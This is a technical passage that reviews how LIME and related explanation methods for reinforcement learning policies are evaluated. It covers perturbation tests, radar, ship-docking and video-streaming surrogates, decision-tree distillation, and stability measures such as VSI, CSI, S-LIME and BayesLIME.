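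Setting features to zero and adding noise to them can rank the same features differently, even for a linear policy. Suppose the output is 3x + v, with x = 0.1 and v = 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and setting v to zero lowers it by 1, so v ranks higher. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the output by 0.24 on average when added to x and by 0.08 when added to v, so x ranks higher. The first test measures each feature's contribution relative to zero, while the second measures its slope. In Cart Pole, the angle of a nearly upright pole is close to zero, so its contribution is small even if its slope is steep.

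Another reason LIME scores well on the noise test, according to Xiong and colleagues, is that both use the output for the same action, whereas SARFA and the blurring method also take the other actions into account.

TabularSHAP, their own method, won seven of the eight zero comparisons. It trains a set of decision trees to copy the policy and then computes Shapley values for the trees, so its success depends on how well the trees imitate the agent. They ranked inputs by both signed importance and absolute size and reported whichever gave the better result, which inflates the results of every method that can produce negative values. For Dunk City Dynasty, LIME took about 10 seconds per explanation and TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds. LIME was also the least stable of the seven methods for Dunk City Dynasty and Flappy Bird, meaning that small changes to a state could change its explanations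 the most.

### When the score and the explanation share a perturbation

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for linear models, the way a deletion test perturbs inputs determines which attribution methods rank them best. Integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion, and gradient times input are best when the test replaces inputs with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when it adds uniform noise. LIME with Gaussian noise and no binning approaches the same average gradient as SmoothGrad, so it should also do well on a noise test. This only partly explains LIME's results in XRL-Bench, which used default settings that, in the lime package, include binning.

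They then tested more than 15 methods with 11 fills on image classifiers. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill. The insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data, so the test mostly measured how quickly a method produced an image that resembled that data. The same problem could arise with Atari agents, which never see a mostly black or noisy screen in play.

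The pattern also appears outside images. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four methods on relational databases. Three removed columns the same way the fidelity score did, and their scores were close together. The fourth removed columns differently, and its scores were very different from theirs.

A test that uses the same perturbation as the explanation is still a useful check on the calculation. If LIME hides patches with black and then fails a black insertion test, the fit is faulty, perhaps because the user drew too few samples or because the superpixels combine objects that the agent treats differently. A pass shows that the ranking holds for that fill, but not that the agent responds in the same way to other changes. A failure with a different fill is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be correct for the fill used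 to produce it.

Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide which perturbations are meaningful for their application. For the docking vessel, a developer concerned about a sensor that reads zero when it breaks should both explain and test the policy with zeros. A developer concerned about small measurement errors should use noise for both. Either test should include random rankings, and the states used for tuning should come from different voyages than those used for testing.

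### Filling hidden patches by inpainting

For images, the lime package by default fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that this hides less from a classifier than filling all hidden superpixels with one colour, especially when the superpixels are small and therefore more uniform. The problem could be severe in Atari games, where many objects have a single flat colour. If a superpixel covers exactly one red brick, its average colour is the same red, so filling it with that colour leaves the image unchanged.

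Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple fills for hidden areas of an image, including black and the average colour of neighbouring patches. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. Their alternative, LILI, changes only the fill, using a generative network to inpaint the hidden area with plausible content.

The inpainting network sometimes restored what it was supposed to remove. In one image, a thin rim of some rose hips remained visible around the hidden patches, and the network redrew the fruit from it. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened each patch by a few pixels, and the network then drew background instead.

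On ImageNet photographs, LILI's altered images were much closer to real ones than LIME's, with a Fréchet inception distance of 6.7 against 30.5. This distance compares the features that a network detects in two sets of images, and lower is better. To assess the explanations, Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the region marked as important and checked whether the classifier still recognised the object. The score rewards small crops and confident predictions. Cropping doesn't require filling in hidden patches, so the score avoids favouring either method's way of hiding them.

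LILI averaged −1.82 on 100 images and LIME averaged −1.63, where lower is better. The difference corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence. This is small compared with the variation between images, and LILI's score comes from the best of four widths tried on the same images. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME.

Inpainting can also improve how explanations are scored. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, inpainted the parts of an image that an explanation ranked most important to resemble the classifier's second choice, then checked whether the prediction switched to that class. The resulting scores clearly separated real explanations from random ones, while scores from the usual methods, such as deleting or blurring pixels, often did not. For a policy, the equivalent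 would be to alter the top-ranked inputs so that the second-choice action becomes the sensible one.

Picard and colleagues object that realistic fills can preserve the information the test should remove. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and the explanation correctly marks the snow, an inpainting network will replace it with more snow. The prediction will then stay the same, and the correct explanation will get a bad score. They propose a fill that does not depend on the image, optimised so that the classifier's last hidden layer is close to zero. In their tests, this fill offered a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data, but it has to be computed separately for each network.

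All three studies used image classifiers. LILI's inpainting network learned from photographs of places and faces, so explaining a game-playing policy would need a network trained on recorded play. The husky problem would also arise for policies with numerical inputs. On the docking vessel's final approach, for example, a realistic fill for the berth distance could be worked out from the obstacle distance, so replacing the berth distance would hardly change the thruster command, even if the policy used only that input.

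### Scoring performance and predictions

Another way to score an explanation is to remove the inputs it marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops as it keeps acting. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly do this. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) designed such a test for a Breakout agent and included LIME among the methods. Performance matters more to most users than a Q-value, and the measure includes later consequences. But one early mistake can take the agent into states it would never normally reach, so a large drop may reflect the difficulty of recovering as well as the importance of the removed inputs.

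*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) scores the predictions that follow from an explanation. Its benchmark uses three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One seeks diamonds, another hoards items and the third avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and writes five predictions of the form "if the state changed in this way, the agent would do that". The benchmark then edits the state, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions. Edits such as removing iron from the map keep the state much closer to real play than blacking out the screen does.

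The benchmark includes SHAP but not LIME. Across 41 scenarios, a dashboard that directly showed the output of SHAP and other tools scored 0.20. A language model that turned that output into fluent text scored about 0.17, hardly more than the 0.14 of a language model with no tools. When the model with tools also tested its claims on the policy before answering, its score rose to 0.46. When it was asked to reflect on its draft without testing the claims, it scored only 0.18.

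The explanation and the score overlap here too, because the system checks its claims by editing states and the benchmark grades them the same way. This is reasonable if users want to know what the agent would do in altered states, but it means the system has already checked its claims on the kind of question the benchmark uses. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not give an unverified system the same number of extra queries to the policy, so some of the gain may come from more information about the agent. The predictions also differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes the whole policy.

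## Experiments on control tasks: radar, ship docking and video streaming

Benchmarks on games test an explanation by altering the agent's inputs, but engineers who work on control tasks more often compare the surrogate's actions with the policy's. They either give both the same state and measure how much their commands differ, or let the surrogate act in the policy's place and record how well it performs. A study of a radar agent shows how both comparisons can give good results even when the surrogate's weights are wrong.

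### A radar agent with related inputs

Lu and colleagues trained their radar agent with DDPG. Ten of its 16 inputs are the estimated x and y positions of five targets, and five are the targets' tracking costs. The last is a price on tracking time, which rises when the agent spends more than 90% of its cycle on tracking and falls when it spends less. The agent outputs five dwell times, the seconds it will spend tracking each target. Its reward in each cycle is

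reward = scanning performance − sum of tracking costs − price × (share of time spent tracking − 0.9)

The scanning performance minus the tracking costs is called the utility.

A tracking cost measures the uncertainty in a target's estimated position, as the sum of the variances of its two coordinates. It tends to rise with distance because the radar measures direction as an angle. An error of 0.001 radians displaces the estimate by 3 metres at 3 km and by 18 metres at 18 km. In the states that Lu and colleagues recorded from the trained agent, cost and distance were strongly correlated.

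LIME adds noise without accounting for this link. The noise can move a target from 3 km to 18 km while leaving its cost at the level of a nearby target. It can even make a cost negative, which is impossible for a sum of variances. Such states never occurred in training, so training didn't shape the agent's responses to them, but LIME still fits its regression to those responses as it does to any others.

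The docking vessel has the same problem for geometric reasons, because its state gives the distance to the berth along the ship's own axes. Suppose the berth is 100 metres dead ahead. If the ship turns 30 degrees on the spot, the berth is then 87 metres ahead and 50 metres to the side. If noise changes only the heading error, the perturbed state still has the berth 100 metres dead ahead, so it describes a ship that has turned and also moved 52 metres. The noise doesn't change the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, so these still correspond to the old position. Gjærum and colleagues note more generally that the inputs of robotic systems are often dependent, whereas SHAP assumes they are independent.

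Whether unrealistic states are a problem depends on what the engineer wants to know. To find out if the radar network responds to cost or to distance, the engineer has to vary one without the other, which creates states that never occur. Both should vary together if the question is how the agent reacts when a target flies away. If the policy were linear everywhere, independent noise would answer both questions because the effects of the two changes would add up, but real networks can behave quite differently outside their training data.

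### DL-LIME: predicting the dependent inputs

Lu and colleagues' remedy is DL-LIME, in which a second neural network keeps the costs consistent with the positions:

1. Train the second network on recorded states to predict the five costs from the other 11 inputs.
2. Add independent noise to those 11 inputs.
3. Fill in the costs with the second network's predictions.
4. Query the policy with all 16 inputs and fit the weighted linear model as before.

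The sampled positions can still be unrealistic, because the radar stops tracking a target once it is more than 20 km away. If the recorded targets were spread evenly over the tracked area, each coordinate would have a standard deviation of 10 km, and noise of that size would push a target at 15 km past the limit in 42% of the samples.

A tracking cost also depends on how much time the agent recently spent on the target, but the second network does not receive this as an input. It therefore predicts much the same cost for a neglected target as for a well-tracked one in the same place. A target might be getting a lot of time because its cost is twice the usual level for its distance. If an operator asks why, DL-LIME's explanation will describe a target with the usual cost, because its samples give the target that cost at every distance.

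The most serious difficulty is that the samples can fail to determine the weights. Suppose that a dwell time rises by 0.2 seconds for each standard deviation of a target's cost, and that the network ignores distance. Suppose also that in every perturbed state, cost rises by exactly one standard deviation for each standard deviation of distance. Weights of 0 for distance and 0.2 for cost fit the samples perfectly, but so do 0.2 and 0, or 0.5 and −0.3. The ridge penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.1 each, so half the importance goes to an input that the network ignores. The split also depends on the units. If cost were recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its numbers would be ten times larger, and the penalty would assign 99% of the effect to cost.

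More samples would not help, because with normal noise, the weight of an ignored input approaches zero as samples are added only if every input varies at least partly on its own. DL-LIME removes all independent variation from the costs. In practice, the relation between position and cost is curved, which helps the regression separate their effects somewhat. A user could help it further by adding random errors to the predicted costs, as large as the second network's errors on recorded states. The samples would stay realistic and would also include neglected targets.

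### What the radar results measure

Lu and colleagues compared LIME and DL-LIME with the policy itself:

| | LIME | DL-LIME | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.27 | 1.95 | – |
| Average utility | 40,100 | 44,900 | 43,900 |
| Share of time steps with the highest utility of the three | 11% | 40% | 49% |
| Seconds per decision explained | 0.42 | 1.70 | – |

The error is the absolute difference between the surrogate's dwell time and the policy's, averaged over the five targets and measured every 500 time steps. The paper gives no unit. If it is seconds, the errors are implausibly large, because a dwell time cannot exceed 2.5 seconds. An agent that keeps to its budget spends at most 2.25 seconds on all five targets together, so a surrogate that always output zero would be off by at most 0.45 seconds per target on average. Such errors would also contradict the paper's plots, in which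 DL-LIME's dwell times follow the agent's closely. A unit such as a percentage of the cycle would fit better. Without a known unit, the result is only relative. DL-LIME's error was 14% lower, and the paper gives no measure of spread or simple baseline for comparison.

It is also doubtful that the surrogates were local, because the kernel gives the perturbed states almost equal weight. Lu and colleagues divide every input by ten million and use a kernel width of 2.5. Two targets on opposite sides of the monitored area are 40 km apart, which becomes 0.004 after the division. Even if all five targets moved that far, the perturbed state would have a kernel weight of 0.99999. A cost would have to change by 25 million square metres to move by one kernel width, which corresponds to a position uncertainty of 5 km.

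They may have standardised the inputs before measuring distances, as the lime package does. A width of 2.5 would then be close to the package's default of 3 for 16 inputs, but would narrow the noise by only 7%. Either way, the size of the noise determines the neighbourhood, and they set it to the full spread of the recorded states, so the result is closer to a linear model of the whole policy than to an explanation of one state.

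The scaling also makes the ridge penalty shrink some weights much more than others. Suppose the positions vary by 10,000 metres and the costs by 1,000 square metres. If the regression uses the divided inputs, as the paper's formula implies, then with 10,000 samples and a penalty of 0.001, the penalty shrinks the weights on the positions by 9% and those on the costs by 91%. Standardising the inputs first would avoid this.

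Neither the error nor the utility tests LIME's weights. A fitted line with a free intercept passes through the average of its data. LIME's samples are centred on the explained state, so apart from sampling noise, the surrogate's output there is the average of the policy's actions over the perturbed states. Reversing the sign of every weight and adjusting the intercept would leave both the error and the utility unchanged. For DL-LIME the weights have some effect, because the predicted costs are not centred exactly on the real ones. The comparison mainly shows that the policy's average action over DL-LIME's samples is closer to its actual action than its average over LIME's samples is. That is good evidence that realistic samples matter, but it does not show that DL-LIME ranks the inputs more accurately.

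To measure utility, Lu and colleagues fitted a new surrogate at every time step and used its dwell times instead of the policy's. DL-LIME earned 2.3% more than the policy, which they count in its favour. But a surrogate is supposed to copy the policy, and a perfect copy would have earned the same. If the agent always gave distant targets too little time, for example, a surrogate that gave them the right amount would earn more but hide the fault from a developer looking for it.

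The surrogate may have achieved higher utility than the policy because the utility leaves out the penalty for exceeding the time budget. The policy was trained to avoid that penalty, whereas a surrogate could gain utility by exceeding the budget. Averaging over thousands of perturbed states may also smooth out erratic dwell times. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. DL-LIME's utility was much closer to the policy's than LIME's was, but similar utility does not guarantee similar actions.

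Lu and colleagues show the explanation weights at two time steps. The most important input for a target's dwell time was consistently that target's own previous cost, and the costs of the other targets also had substantial weights. This makes sense for an agent that divides a fixed amount of time among targets. But DL-LIME calculates the costs from the positions, and the two have different units, so the ranking does not prove that the network responds to cost instead of position. An engineer could check this directly with a few queries by changing only one target's cost in the explained state, then only its position, and comparing the policy's outputs.

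A DL-LIME explanation takes 1.70 seconds, four times as long as LIME but within the radar's 2.5-second cycle. Using fewer samples shortens the time but increases the error.

### Three explanations of a docking agent

Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and linear model trees to a docking agent trained with PPO, and discussed how well each method's properties suit such an agent. A master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), later used LIME and SHAP on PPO agents that, like the earlier agent, had nine inputs and five commands. It concludes that more research is needed on how to use the resulting insight in practice.

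The three methods measure different things, so they can disagree even when each is exactly right. Suppose that near the current state a thruster's force in kilonewtons is d − 40u, where d is the distance to the berth in metres and u is the forward speed in metres per second. The vessel is 30 metres away and moving at 0.5 metres per second, so the force is 10 kilonewtons. Let the standard deviations be 30 metres and 1 metre per second. The explanations are then:

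| Method | Distance to the berth | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, slope per standard deviation | 30 | −40 |
| Linear model tree, share of the contributions | 60% | −40% |
| Kernel SHAP, compared with a vessel at 50 metres and the same speed | −20 | 0 |

LIME ranks speed first and the tree ranks distance first. Kernel SHAP gives speed zero importance and distance a negative importance, because the vessel is closer than the reference. Agreement between the methods is therefore a poor test of how good they are unless the user first converts their results to the same quantity.

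Gjærum and colleagues chose trees partly for their speed. Once built, a tree with its deepest leaf at depth 12 needs at most 12 comparisons to find the right leaf. The leaf's five short linear equations then provide both the predicted commands and the explanation. LIME has to query the network thousands of times for every state. With 5,000 samples and the docking network's 166,000 parameters, this takes about 830 million multiplications, which a modern laptop can do in well under a second. Kernel SHAP takes more computation if it averages over many reference states. Nine inputs have 512 subsets, so with 100 reference states for each subset, an exact calculation takes 51,200 evaluations. The tree's speed is an advantage for a seafarer watching a display that updates continuously, but it hardly matters to a developer who examines one decision after a test run.

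A LIME fit explains the policy for only one state, whereas a person could in principle understand the whole policy by reading a tree. Gjærum and colleagues admit, however, that their trees are too large for this.

### How closely the trees match the docking policy

Gjærum and colleagues build a tree from recorded states and the policy's commands. At each step, the algorithm tries many thresholds for each input, fits linear equations to the states on both sides, and looks for the split that most reduces the squared error. It stops when the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. Because it never revises a split, it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a bad one.

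Their first tree had 681 leaves and was very sensitive to the data, so they repeated the process ten times, each time letting the tree steer the vessel and adding states from the episodes in which it failed. In later work, Gjærum and colleagues had the algorithm look for splits first on position and heading, then on the nearest obstacle, and only then on velocity. This order made the repeated data collection unnecessary and cut the time to build a tree with 50 leaves from 171 to 118 seconds. The table shows the average absolute error of each tree.

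| Command | Range | 681 leaves, any order | 467 leaves, any order | 100 leaves, fixed order | 312 leaves, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force, first stern thruster (kN) | −70 to 100 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Force, second stern thruster (kN) | −70 to 100 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Angle, first stern thruster (degrees) | −90 to 90 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Angle, second stern thruster (degrees) | −90 to 90 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
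| Force, bow thruster (kN) | −50 to 50 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The 681-leaf tree was tested on different episodes, so only the other three trees are directly comparable. Of those, the 100-leaf tree was more accurate on every command than the 467-leaf tree. Using knowledge of the task to order the inputs sensibly improved accuracy more than adding leaves did.

For the 312-leaf tree, the error in the first thruster's force averages 3.6 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 7.8, so most errors are small but a few are several times the average. The effect of an error in a thruster's angle depends on the thruster's force, so Gjærum and colleagues also compared the total forces and turning moment on the vessel under the tree and the policy. They found these very similar, though not identical.

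A tree can steer the vessel by itself, whereas the radar surrogates needed the original policy at every step to supply data for the next fit. The 681-leaf tree hit an obstacle in about 3% more episodes than the policy did. In the episodes where only the tree failed, the tree and the policy typically followed similar paths, and Gjærum and colleagues argue that the explanations remain useful there. The paths differed most when the policy itself failed, so the tree is least reliable in the episodes a developer would most want explained. Gjærum and colleagues suggest alerting a supervisor whenever the tree and the policy disagree.

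In another test, the tree took a different route from the policy and still reached the berth, but with a lower total reward. A developer who checked only whether the vessel docked would have counted this as a perfect match. Gjærum and colleagues raise the possibility that a tree could replace the network if it performed well enough. Its equations would then describe the controller correctly, because the tree would be the controller. However, their policy still performed better than the trees.

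An explanation based only on the equation in the leaf also gives every input zero importance when the leaf's command is constant, even though the inputs determined which leaf applied. It can also change abruptly when the vessel crosses the boundary between two leaves. In the first paper, the importances changed rapidly between about step 250 and step 750 of one episode, a period that covers most of the approach.

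The importances in these papers are contributions, not slopes, which affects how to check them. Once the vessel had reached the berth, the tree's highest importances were for the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues considered this correct because the distances to the berth were almost constant while the obstacle inputs and the turning speed kept changing. Only a changing input can explain why a command changes, but a constant input can still make the largest contribution to the command's value.

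Gjærum (2023) stresses in the doctoral thesis *Machine learning in robotics* that the explanations are valid only as far as the tree resembles the policy. This also applies to trees that approximate Q-values. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) found that removing branches after building such a tree brought its Q-values closer to the agent's, while restricting its growth beforehand made little consistent difference. The user can check the resemblance for any single decision by comparing the tree's command with the policy's before reading the explanation.

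### A video-streaming policy

Pensieve is a reinforcement learning agent that chooses the quality of an online video. It downloads the video in chunks of about four seconds and picks one of six bitrates for each, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. Its 25 inputs include recent download speeds, the previous bitrate and the amount of video in the buffer. A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and the video stalls if the buffer runs empty.

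Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, built a tool called Metis that converts such a policy into a decision tree. As in the first docking study, they collect additional data where the tree goes wrong. The network takes over from there, and its actions become new training examples. They also sample states more often when a bad action would do more harm, measured by the state value minus the lowest Q-value. Choosing a very large chunk when the buffer is almost empty causes a long stall, so the tree has to get such states right. LIME has no equivalent, because its kernel weights depend only on distance.

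With 200 leaves, the tree chose the same bitrate as Pensieve in 84.3% of cases, and viewing quality fell by less than 2%. Both can be true if most of the disagreements hardly affect the viewer. Agreement matters more for explanations, though, because in about one decision in six the tree would explain a bitrate that Pensieve did not choose.

In an appendix that was not peer-reviewed, Meng and colleagues compare their trees with LIME and with LEMNA, a related method that uses a mixture of regressions. The comparison also covers AuTO, a system that schedules traffic in data centres and has separate agents for long and short data flows. They grouped the recorded states by similarity into between 1 and 50 clusters and fitted one linear model to each cluster, rather than fitting LIME around individual states. They repeated this 100 times. The trees matched the policies much better than either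 alternative. For Pensieve, even a tree with 20 leaves did better than the best result that LIME or LEMNA achieved with up to 50 clusters. For AuTO's long-flow agent, the tree's accuracy was 93.6%. For the short-flow agent, LIME's fit broke down with five or more clusters.

The experiment fairly compares two ways to approximate a whole policy, but it gives little evidence about LIME as people normally use it. With 50 clusters, each equation covers 2% of the recorded states on average. The clustering does not take the policy's choices into account, so one cluster may contain states in which Pensieve picks very different bitrates, whereas a tree places its boundaries where the choice changes. A surrogate fitted around one state does not have to cover a whole cluster, and the experiment did not measure how well such a surrogate would match Pensieve near that state.

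The Metis study makes a better case for trees by showing that one helped the researchers improve a network. The top two levels of the tree for Pensieve split the states by the previous bitrate, which earlier hand-written rules had not done. Meng and colleagues then changed the network so that this input fed directly into the output layer, and retrained it. Viewing quality on the test set rose by 5.1% on average, and the new network needed 550,000 fewer training epochs to reach the quality of the old one. A developer could have found the same pattern by averaging LIME explanations over many states, but a single explanation would not have shown that it held across the whole policy.

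The tree also reproduced Pensieve's weaknesses. On a connection with a constant 3,000 kilobits per second, Pensieve kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300, although a setting of 2,850 was available, and its buffer repeatedly filled and emptied. The tree did the same. On a connection of 1,300 kilobits per second, the quality scores were 0.983 for Pensieve and 0.986 for the tree, while a simple rule based on the buffer scored 1.050. The tree's similar performance is more convincing than the radar surrogate's higher utility because the tree also behaved like Pensieve.

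### Other surrogates for the whole policy

More recent methods also try to describe the whole policy. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, calculates the Shapley values of every input in many recorded states, groups the states with similar values, and looks for points on the boundary between groups. It then fits a simple model to the states at those points. The original version handled only tasks with two actions and few inputs, such as Cart Pole. Qian and colleagues extended it to more actions by running the trained policy at each boundary point to find the action it outputs.

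In the Atari tests of this version, a network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs of groups and therefore 36 boundary points, very little data for a model with 16 inputs and nine possible answers. The resulting tree is short, but its first split is on whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents. A reader can therefore follow the tree by hand without learning anything about the game. LIME on superpixels at least refers to visible parts of the screen.

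*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* describes a method closer to linear model trees. It places reference points among the recorded states and gives each its own linear function. The action in any state is determined by the function of the nearest reference point. The method adds points where the agent's Q-value network rates the surrogate's actions as poor. The table gives the average results of 20 runs on four control tasks.

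| Task | Return of the policy | Return of the surrogate | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

These returns measure how well the surrogate performs, not how often it takes the same action as the original policy. When the method placed new points at random instead, it needed about two to three times as many functions.

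In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One run produced only three functions, one of which sets the force to −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the position and v the velocity. At x = −0.57, this gives −0.51 when the car is standing still and +0.28 when it is rolling to the right at 0.02. The function shows that the agent pushes in the direction the car is already moving. Near the top of the hill, the force is a constant 1, so the weights there are zero. As with the docking trees, the boundary of the region explains the action, but the weights don't include it. A LIME fit with enough noise to cross that boundary would give position and velocity some weight.

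### When one local fit is the better choice

A surrogate for the whole policy is worth building if people will ask about many decisions, need answers in real time, or want to know where the policy's behaviour changes. Building it requires recorded data from every situation that matters, and the developer has to rebuild it each time the policy is retrained.

A single local fit is suited to investigating one decision, particularly when the whole-policy surrogate gives a different action in that state. It also suits policies that are too complicated for a short description. The walker's surrogate, for example, had more than a hundred linear functions and still lost over a quarter of the return. A LIME fit around one of the walker's states can use all its samples on that state. The user still has to choose the noise, and the radar study shows how easily a fit intended to be local can cover almost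 everything.

When dependent inputs can be calculated exactly, doing so is better than using a second network. A harbour map gives the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle for any position and heading. A developer could therefore perturb the ship's position, heading and velocities, calculate the remaining inputs from the map, and fit the surrogate to the perturbed quantities alone. The obstacle inputs would then have no separate weights, and the weight on position would include their effect. To find out whether the network uses the obstacle distance itself, the developer would still have to change that input on its own, which would produce a state that could never occur in the harbour.

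## Repeatability and manipulation

If a developer runs LIME twice on the same docking command, the two rankings of the inputs may differ, because each run draws new random samples. The ranking can also change when the vessel moves slightly between time steps, or when the developer picks another kernel width, sample count or number of bins. These causes need different remedies, although *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, treats them as a single stability problem. Drawing more samples reduces the differences between runs, but two kernel widths can still give different rankings with any number of samples.

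### The standard error of a surrogate weight

A deterministic policy always returns the same command for the same state, so it adds no noise to the regression. Runs differ because a linear equation cannot reproduce a curved policy exactly, and each set of samples covers the curve differently. Let rᵢ be the surrogate's error on sample i, wᵢ the sample's kernel weight, and xᵢ the value of one input, measured from its weighted average. If the inputs vary independently, that input's surrogate weight has a standard error of about

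√(Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²rᵢ²) / Σ wᵢxᵢ²

This is the typical distance between the result of one run and the average over many runs. If the policy is linear wherever the samples fall, every rᵢ is zero, and all runs without a ridge penalty give the same result.

When the typical error r and the spread s of the input are unrelated to the kernel weights, the formula simplifies to

r / (s√n_eff), with n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

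The effective number of samples, n_eff, equals the number drawn if all the kernel weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight. Drawing four times as many samples halves the standard error.

The table shows the full formula's results for the docking vessel, with nine standardised inputs, noise of one standard deviation, 5,000 samples and the lime package's kernel. The calculation uses an assumed typical surrogate error of 5 kilonewtons.

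| Kernel width | Effective samples | Standard error (kN per standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 (default) | 4,416 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1,370 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | No reliable fit |

At a width of 0.3, the surrogate fits ten coefficients to roughly one sample. The table somewhat overstates the standard error for narrow kernels, because a smooth policy is easier to fit in a small neighbourhood. At a width of 0.5, the surrogate's typical error would fall to about a quarter, which would reduce the standard error to 0.28, still almost four times the value at the default width. If the developer instead draws noise of the equivalent size, 0.45 standard deviations, and leaves out the kernel, all 5,000 samples count equally and the standard error is 0.04.

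### Stability indices

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures of agreement between repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected inputs that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same surrogate weight overlap. They tested the indices on a credit-scoring model with 20 inputs, running LIME ten times on one customer and keeping seven inputs each time. Both indices were high with well-chosen settings and revealed instability with a deliberately poor kernel width and penalty.

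The VSI should be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random selections of seven inputs from 20 share 35% of their inputs on average. For the docking vessel, with seven inputs from nine, the figure is 78%, so a VSI of 80% would be almost no evidence of stability.

The CSI has a deeper problem. If the confidence intervals were accurate, about 99% of pairs would overlap, however widely the weights varied between runs, because less stable weights would have wider intervals. A low CSI therefore indicates that the intervals are too narrow. Visani and colleagues use the variance formula

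σ²(ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWZ (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹

and estimate σ² from the weighted squared errors divided by the number of samples minus the number of inputs. This treats a low kernel weight as a sign of a noisy output, and in effect it counts the samples drawn instead of the effective samples. For the docking vessel at a width of 0.5, without a penalty, the intervals would be about seven times too narrow, and only 29% of pairs would overlap. The index can warn of very uneven kernel weights, but it does not measure how much an explanation varies.

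A more direct check is to repeat the explanation and report the standard deviation of each weight. A few runs can be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that the number of runs had little effect on its own stability measure for LIME, although five runs gave a slight overestimate on one dataset.

Explanations tend to be less stable when inputs are longer. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used the VSI to measure LIME's stability on classifiers that predict how a business process will end from the steps so far. The correlation between the average number of steps and LIME's stability was −0.66 for a neural network, but only −0.16 for a model made of decision trees. Explanations of a policy that receives many successive frames could also be less stable.

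### Drawing more samples, or better ones

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the data determine the number of samples. Their method builds the list of inputs one at a time with Lasso, and at each step it tests whether the best candidate is significantly ahead of the runner-up. If not, it calculates how many samples would settle the question and starts again:

new sample count = old sample count × (z required / z observed)²

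Here z is the lead divided by its standard error. If 1,000 samples give a z of 0.5 and the test requires 1.645, the method draws about 10,800. If two inputs were equally important, the method would never stop sampling, so the user sets a maximum number of samples.

They repeated each explanation 20 times and used the Jaccard index to measure agreement between the lists. The index is the number of inputs that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. On a tumour classifier, LIME's five-input lists scored 0.59 and S-LIME's scored 0.85. The gap was wider for a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly records of 25 measurements. LIME treats these as 600 separate inputs, and in one patient even its top input was inconsistent, with a score of 0.37. S-LIME, with up to 100,000 samples, scored 1.0. S-LIME would change little for the docking vessel, because a list of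 all nine inputs requires no selection.

BayesLIME, from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, adds an interval to each surrogate weight that shows how uncertain it is. In one of their examples, LIME ranked the inputs differently with 100 samples and with 2,000. The intervals overlapped at 100 samples, which warned that the order was not yet settled. For inputs that are either on or off, the method also estimates the total number of samples needed:

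N = 4r² / (target standard error)²

The formula has a factor of 4 because an input that is on half the time has a variance of 1/4. Suppose the surrogate for an action probability has a typical error of 0.2, and the user wants each weight to within ±0.02 with 95% confidence. The target standard error is then 0.02 / 1.96 = 0.0102, and N is about 1,540. Like the CSI, this formula ignores the effective number of samples, so it underestimates N when the kernel weights are very uneven.

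Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. But BayesLIME returns the same weights as LIME when both use the same samples, kernel and penalty, so the intervals themselves cannot add stability. Their method can also choose samples where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, which made explanations up to twice as fast. This saves little time when the policy is a small network, because small networks are quick to query.

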